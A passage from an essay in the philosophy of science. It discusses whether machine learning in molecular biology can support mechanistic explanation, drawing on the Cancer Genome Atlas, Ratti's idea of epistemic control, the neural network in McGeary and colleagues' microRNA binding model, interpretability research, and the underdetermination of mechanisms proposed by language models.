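One could therefore see the Atlas as a first step towards explanation. Plutynski takes a similar view in response to an earlier paper by Ratti, which separated descriptive data mining in cancer genomics from the explanatory search for mechanisms. She thinks the Atlas blurs this division because researchers identify mechanisms piece by piece. According to Scientific American's *End of cancer-genome project prompts rethink*, as the project wound down, some scientists wanted to study next how the mutations they had found influence the development of cancer.

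López-Rubio and Ratti answer the objection in a footnote. They grant that biologists can use machine learning to pick out a few genes and then build a simple mechanistic model. But they say the tools are also meant to characterise the complexity of biological systems, and that a model of a few genes captures only a small, local part of that complexity.

That is true, but it applies to mechanistic models in general. The model of bacterial restriction leaves out nearly everything else in the cell and still explains why the cell's own DNA survives. A model of a few cancer genes might explain one feature of a tumour, such as why its cells keep dividing. The footnote gives a reason to doubt that a small model could explain a whole tumour, but not that machine learning can help explain part of one. A critic has since used a study of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes, to argue that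 it can.

### Ratti on control over machine learning

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, returns to cancer genomics to answer the philosopher Paul Humphreys. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) credits Humphreys with introducing epistemic opacity into philosophy. He calls a process opaque to people if, because of their nature, they can't know everything about it that is relevant to the knowledge it produces. Humphreys first applied the idea to computer simulations and later to machine learning. In a neural network, many nodes together represent one feature, and each node helps represent many features, so scientists can't assume that a node stands for one thing in the world. Humphreys worried that computers that represent the world this way would push scientists out of the centre of science.

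Ratti restates the worry as a loss of "epistemic control", an idea he adapts from debates about autonomous weapons. Scientists have epistemic control over an instrument, method or model to the extent that it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires that what it does conforms to the standards of their field, and that they can establish this. Tracing requires that at least one scientist can follow how it arrives at its result, in terms the field accepts. Ratti illustrates both with the polymerase chain reaction, a standard technique for copying DNA. Biologists can check each step against current standards (tracking) and explain how the steps led to the result (tracing).

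Ratti accepts that opacity can reduce control, but argues that this is a problem only for some goals. To explain a cancer with a machine-learning model, biologists would have to match the model's components to things like genes and proteins, and the relations between those components to interactions in the cell. He calls this "an impossible task", citing the joint article, so the tracking condition fails for this goal. To classify cancers, biologists only need to compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. The condition can then hold even if nobody can interpret the model's inner workings.

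The glioblastoma subtypes fit this account well. Researchers found that the four groups were unstable by clustering more tumours, without needing to know the mechanism. But opacity can cause trouble for classification too, as one of Ratti's own examples shows. A neural network may learn to tell cancer from healthy tissue by using non-medical information accidentally left in the images. Its answers will look right on any test images with the same flaw. Scientists who can't see what the network relies on need an independent check to catch the error, and one won't always be available.

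Ratti also answers Humphreys that people make many of the choices that shape a machine-learning system, such as which data to use and how to measure success. For a tumour detector, precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of actual tumours that it finds. Its designers must decide how much weight to give each, depending on whether they consider a false alarm or a missed tumour the more serious mistake. These choices give scientists partial control over a system, but don't make its internal representations easier to interpret.

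Ratti thinks the tools influence scientists in turn. He borrows the philosopher Hans Radder's idea that a technology works properly only if the people around it behave in ways that allow it to. Machine learning is good at prediction and classification, so biologists who want to get the most out of it have to put those goals ahead of mechanistic explanation. Ratti warns that whole fields may drift towards some aims and neglect others without noticing.

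The joint article had already described a shift in molecular biology from explanation towards prediction. In the 2026 chapter, Ratti adds a reason for the shift and says scientists should guard against it. He keeps the claim that good machine-learning models are too large to become mechanistic explanations, but offers little new evidence for it. He cites the statistician Leo Breiman's remark that a boundary separating the classes is more likely to exist when there are more features. But he also notes that adding features helps only up to a point, which in Ellrott and colleagues' classifiers was usually about ten features.

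It is also hard to argue from the Atlas that the tools caused the shift. NIH promised new diagnostic tests and therapies when it announced the pilot, before the project had sequenced any tumours. Plutynski describes significant pressure on the researchers to publish and to show possible clinical uses. In *Large-scale biology*, Ratti and Stoeger use the Atlas as an example of how a large project can set the agenda for other molecular biology labs by limiting which hypotheses they pursue. A funder that wants diagnostic tests has reason to favour classification whatever tools its researchers use.

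## Machine learning as part of a mechanistic explanation

Fridolin Gross, a philosopher at the University of Bordeaux, used microRNAs to argue against López-Rubio and Ratti. In *The Explanatory Role of Machine Learning in Molecular Biology*, he complains that philosophers treat machine learning and mechanistic modelling as if scientists had to choose between them. He thinks biologists often combine them. His main example is *The biochemical basis of microRNA targeting efficacy* (McGeary, Lin et al., 2019), a study from David Bartel's laboratory at MIT.

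### How strongly microRNAs bind

To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into a messenger RNA. A microRNA is a much shorter RNA, about 22 nucleotides (chemical "letters") long. It sits inside a protein called Argonaute and pairs with matching letters on a messenger RNA. Argonaute then causes the cell to break down the messenger RNA or stop translating it, so the cell makes less of the protein. Most human genes are targets of at least one microRNA.

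Biologists want to predict how much a microRNA reduces the level of each messenger. The pairing mainly involves the "seed", a short stretch near the start of the microRNA, but sites with the same seed match can differ greatly in strength. The usual chemical rules for RNA pairing predict these differences poorly, because Argonaute changes how the microRNA binds. One of the best earlier tools, TargetScan, relied on correlations instead. It explained only 14% of the variation in how much messenger levels changed after researchers added a microRNA to cells.

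McGeary and colleagues measured the binding directly. They loaded Argonaute with one microRNA, mixed it at five concentrations with a large collection of random RNA molecules, and sequenced the ones that bound to it. From the results they calculated the relative binding strength of 262,144 12-letter sequences, all those with at least four consecutive letters of the ideal target site. These make up one in 64 of all possible 12-letter sequences. They did this for six microRNAs.

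McGeary and colleagues learned something about the mechanism from these measurements before any neural network was involved. For example, the two letters on either side of a site could change its binding strength about 100-fold. They found that most of this effect arose because some neighbouring letters make the RNA more likely to fold back on itself and hide the site.

### A mechanism with a neural network inside

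McGeary and colleagues then built a "biochemical model" of what happens in the cell. In simplified form, it has two steps. The first gives the fraction of time that a microRNA complex occupies a site:

occupancy = *a* / (*a* + *K*)

Here *a* is the concentration of free complexes, and *K* measures how weakly the site binds. When *a* equals *K*, a complex occupies the site half the time. Adding up the occupancies of all the sites on a messenger gives *N*, the average number of complexes on it. In the second step, these complexes speed up the messenger's decay:

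decay rate = normal rate × (1 + 1.8*N*)

The value 1.8 comes from fitting the model to data. If a messenger has two sites and a complex occupies each of them half the time, *N* is 1, the messenger decays 2.8 times as fast as normal, and its level falls to about 36% of normal. If an experimenter mutates one site so that nothing binds there, *N* drops to 0.5 and the level should rise to about 53% of normal. A biologist can work this out on paper and then check it in the lab, so the model supports a precise build-it test.

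The biochemical model needs a value of *K* for every site, however, and measuring binding for every known microRNA would be impractical. McGeary and colleagues therefore trained a convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition, to predict binding strength from the first 10 letters of a microRNA and 12 letters of a possible target. They trained the network and the biochemical model together on more than 1.5 million measured binding strengths and 68,112 measurements of messenger levels, adjusting both models to reduce the prediction errors for the two kinds of measurement at once. The messenger levels came from 16 experiments in which they had added a microRNA to cells.

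They tested the result in a different human cell line, on 12 microRNAs they had not used in training. The table gives the share of variation in messenger levels that each model explained in this test and in an earlier test that used measured binding strengths and no neural network.

| Model | Five microRNAs, measured binding | Twelve new microRNAs, predicted binding |
|---|---|---|
| TargetScan | 28% (after retraining) | 13% |
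| Biochemical model | 34% | 18% |
| Biochemical model with three extra features | 37% | 20% |

Gross reports a 50% improvement over the best existing tools. This is the increase from 13% to 20% in the last column, so the best model still left most of the variation unexplained. Some of the unexplained variation was experimental noise or the indirect effects of other genes changing. McGeary and colleagues estimate that their model explained about half of the variation that microRNAs cause directly.

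One of the three extra features is how well evolution has preserved a site, which is a sign that the site matters rather than part of how it works. Without the extra features, the improvement over TargetScan is a little under 40%.

### Where explanations stop

Gross's argument depends on the network predicting binding strength, which is a property of particular molecules. The biochemical model then shows what follows from that property. Biologists can use the two together to explain that a messenger RNA becomes scarce because complexes bind to its sites and each bound complex speeds up the RNA's decay. A program that goes straight from a patient's genes to a diagnosis skips all the steps in between.

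An opponent might object that the explanation is incomplete, since nobody can say why the network predicts strong binding for one sequence and weak binding for another. Gross answers that every mechanistic explanation is incomplete at some level, because biologists don't trace mechanisms down to particle physics. He cites Machamer, Darden and Craver, who wrote in 2000 that mechanistic explanations "bottom out" at a level the field takes for granted. If McGeary and colleagues had measured every binding strength, biologists would have accepted the measurements as part of a mechanism, even though measurements don't explain why two molecules bind either.

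The comparison with measurement is persuasive, though a prediction can fail for molecules unlike those in the training data. For miR-190a, one of the 12 test microRNAs, the model performed substantially worse when it included the network's predictions for unusual types of site. The bottom level also depends on what a researcher wants to explain. McGeary and colleagues wanted to know why binding strength varies, and found part of the answer in folding. The network leaves that question open, but someone studying the regulation of one gene can ignore it.

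Gross also makes the bolder claim that a network like this could count as a theory of microRNA binding. He contrasts it with climate models in which neural networks represent cloud formation and fail at temperatures outside their training range. Temperatures can always exceed those on record, while the number of short RNA sequences is finite. But the data may still cover only a small part of a finite problem. Humans have between 600 and 2,000 microRNAs, and McGeary and colleagues measured binding for six, one of them from a worm.

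### What Gross's case refutes

López-Rubio and Ratti argue that anyone who wants "the best machine learning performances" cannot produce a full mechanistic explanation, because nobody could turn the predictive model itself into one. Gross doesn't need to dispute this, since McGeary and colleagues wrote the mechanistic part themselves and used the network to fill in its numbers. López-Rubio and Ratti also accept in a footnote that traditional molecular biology can coexist with the kind driven by machine learning.

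The two sides do disagree about the trade-off between prediction and explanation. In the microRNA study, a neural network helped a mechanistic model by extending it to molecules whose binding nobody had measured. The biochemical model also predicted better than a tool based on correlations, although López-Rubio and Ratti expect mechanistic models to predict complex systems poorly.

This second result is weaker than it looks, because TargetScan is a regression on a limited set of features, and McGeary and colleagues did not compare their model with a large network trained to go directly from sequences to messenger levels. They suggest that further progress may come from machine learning on entire messenger sequences. At least one later tool works from sequence alone, according to the title of *miRBind2 enables sequence-only prediction of miRNA binding and transcript repression*. If such networks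 predict best, biologists may again have to choose between the most accurate model and the one that shows the mechanism.

López-Rubio and Ratti could also repeat their point that a simple mechanism captures only a small part of a complex system. But the same two equations apply here to thousands of messengers. The whole model is enormous by their definition of size, yet a biologist can use it for one messenger without thinking about the others. The model does not show how a change in one gene spreads to the rest of the cell, so their objection still applies there.

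Joint training raises a problem that Gross doesn't discuss. Van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska (2026), in *When Everyone Can Build a Model*, warn that when researchers fit a learned component together with mechanistic equations, it can compensate for errors in the equations, so that the combined model fits the data even if the mechanism is wrong. For example, if the biochemical model overestimated how much each bound complex speeds up decay, the network could offset the error by predicting weaker binding.

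In this study the risk seems limited, because the network also had to match the measured binding strengths, and the biochemical model had already done well without the network. The risk is greater for the 11 microRNAs in the training data that had no binding measurements, because the network's predictions for them only had to produce the right messenger RNA levels.

### Understanding a model and understanding with a model

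Gross borrows a distinction from the philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart between understanding a model and understanding the world with a model. López-Rubio and Ratti make a similar distinction. Chemists once thought that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. A person can understand this theory perfectly and still not understand combustion, because phlogiston doesn't exist.

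The microRNA study raises the opposite question, whether someone can understand the world with a model they don't fully understand. Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, ask how models help people understand biology, setting aside how the models work internally. They consider several standards for understanding, including de Regt's, which requires that scientists can reason about a theory's consequences without exact calculation. The biochemical model meets this standard, since it is clear without calculation that removing a binding site should leave more messenger RNA. Biologists can see this without reasoning through the neural network, which does not meet the standard.

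The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues, as Gross reports, that understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, rather than by the model's complexity or opacity. Her example is a deep-learning model that predicts patients' health from their medical records. The distinction also matters for the pneumonia model that Buijsman discussed, which would mislead doctors about asthma even if they could follow every step of its calculation.

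The microRNA network does well by this standard. McGeary and colleagues compared its predictions with what happened in cells, and for the main types of site, the predicted binding strengths accounted for 76% of the variation in average repression. But this evidence is for the network as part of the biochemical model. *miRBench*, a set of tests for microRNA tools, lists the same network as a stand-alone predictor that scores every 12-letter stretch of a possible target and keeps the highest score. Used this way, the network may help to find binding sites, but it doesn't show what binding does to the messenger RNA.

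### Studying networks as biologists study organisms

Researchers can struggle to gather evidence about a model's link to the world if they don't know what the model relies on. Interpretability research tries to find this out. Many of its methods explain single decisions, for example by showing which parts of an image most influenced a classification. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that such methods don't reveal how a network works as a whole. They propose that researchers study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking them down into functional parts, locating those parts and experimenting on them.

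One of their examples is CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers who studied the network's internals found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image would not explain why CLIP relied on it.

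In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) describes the same approach in the terms of the new mechanists. Researchers decompose the network, localize each function in some component, and then recompose the parts into an account of how the whole network works. Single artificial neurons are often the wrong parts to look for, so researchers also search for circuits, which are groups of connected units that perform a function together. In one of Rabiza's cases, a team at OpenAI studied a circuit that detects curves in images. They worked out what algorithm it seemed to follow, then set out to reimplement it from scratch in a new network, which is close to a literal build-it test.

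Such circuits, like the language model Buijsman discussed, suggest that people can understand parts of a very large network. But Kästner and Crook acknowledge that the work is slow and laborious, and explaining one circuit is much less than explaining a whole network.

An account of a network trained on RNA would, like Buijsman's extracted causal graphs, describe only the network. Biologists would still have to show that molecules behave in a corresponding way.

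The microRNA network makes this step easier than most because its designers built some biology into it. The first layer processes pairs of single letters, one from the microRNA and one from the target, and the second processes pairs of neighbouring letters. Gross cites a later study he co-wrote (Soutschek and colleagues, 2022) as showing that the network can be used to estimate how much individual letters of a microRNA matter for binding. This is localization in the mechanists' terms. It suggests which letters to mutate in an experiment but doesn't show what they do physically, and biologists already knew that the seed matters most.

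### Mechanisms proposed in words

Ratti and López-Rubio did not consider systems built on large language models, which can propose a mechanism in ordinary sentences. Their argument about size barely applies to these systems. The language model may have billions of parameters, but the mechanism it proposes can be a paragraph long, and a biologist can read it and plan a build-it test. The proposed mechanism is an intelligible how-possibly model by their own definitions, but it is hard to know whether it is true.

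McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a mechanism because many incompatible mechanisms can produce the same data. In the nineteenth century, many people believed that bad air caused epidemics. Foul smells did predict disease, and cleaning up cities often improved health. Germ theory fitted the same observations, since sewage carries germs as well as smells. More observations of the same kind could not have decided between the two theories. Researchers had to separate the smell from the germs, for instance by comparing people whose water came from different sources.

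Suppose two mechanisms produce exactly the same data, but the answer to some question, such as what a drug would do, depends on which mechanism is real. Any method that uses only the data must behave identically in both cases. If it returns the answer that fits the first mechanism with probability *p*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p* when the first mechanism is real and with probability at least *p* when the second is. One of these is always at least one half, so in the worst case the method does no better than a coin toss, however much data it has.

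McCormick illustrates this with Gregor Mendel's peas. When Mendel crossed hybrid plants with one another, his theory of inheritance predicted round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas in the ratio 9:3:3:1. In a rival account without inheritance, each pea is round with probability ¾ and, independently, yellow with probability ¾. This account predicts the same ratio. But if a breeder crosses a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant, Mendel's theory predicts 25% of each type, while the rival still predicts 56% round yellow. Both accounts are easy to understand, so the problem has nothing to do with model size.

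McCormick also simulated the experiment with small neural networks. He trained 60 of them on the original cross alone and used each to predict the offspring of a round yellow and a wrinkled green plant. He then trained another 60 on data that also included this second type of cross, with labels showing which cross each pea came from. Among the networks with nearly the best accuracy, the average disagreement fell from 0.095 to 0.029, where zero means they all give the same probabilities. The drop is unsurprising because the second group had been trained on the type of cross being predicted, but it supports his advice to collect data that can separate the rival mechanisms instead of more data of the same kind.

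Scientists have always been prone to settle on one explanation too early, and McCormick worries that language models make this fast and easy to do on a large scale. He gives no figures for how often this happens, and he accepts that a well-designed system could list the rival mechanisms and suggest experiments to distinguish them. *Unsatz* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which a researcher adds a pulse of one population to a small ecosystem and watches how another responds, to find out whether the two compete directly or only by using up the same nutrient. The paper also criticizes tests of automated discovery for largely taking a model's basic structure as given, so a good score on them would be weak evidence that a system can choose the right structure.

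Experiments don't automatically settle the matter either, because rival mechanisms can predict the same result. Suppose a language model proposed that the modification enzyme in the bacterial example protects the cell's DNA by attaching to the restriction enzyme and disabling it. A biologist could test this by stopping the cell from making the modification enzyme. The restriction enzyme would cut up the cell's DNA, as predicted, and the proposal would pass its build-it test. But the true mechanism, methylation, predicts the same result. To tell the two mechanisms apart, the biologist could purify DNA from a normal cell and mix it with the restriction enzyme alone. The DNA would be cut if the modification enzyme worked by disabling the restriction enzyme, but it survives because it is methylated.
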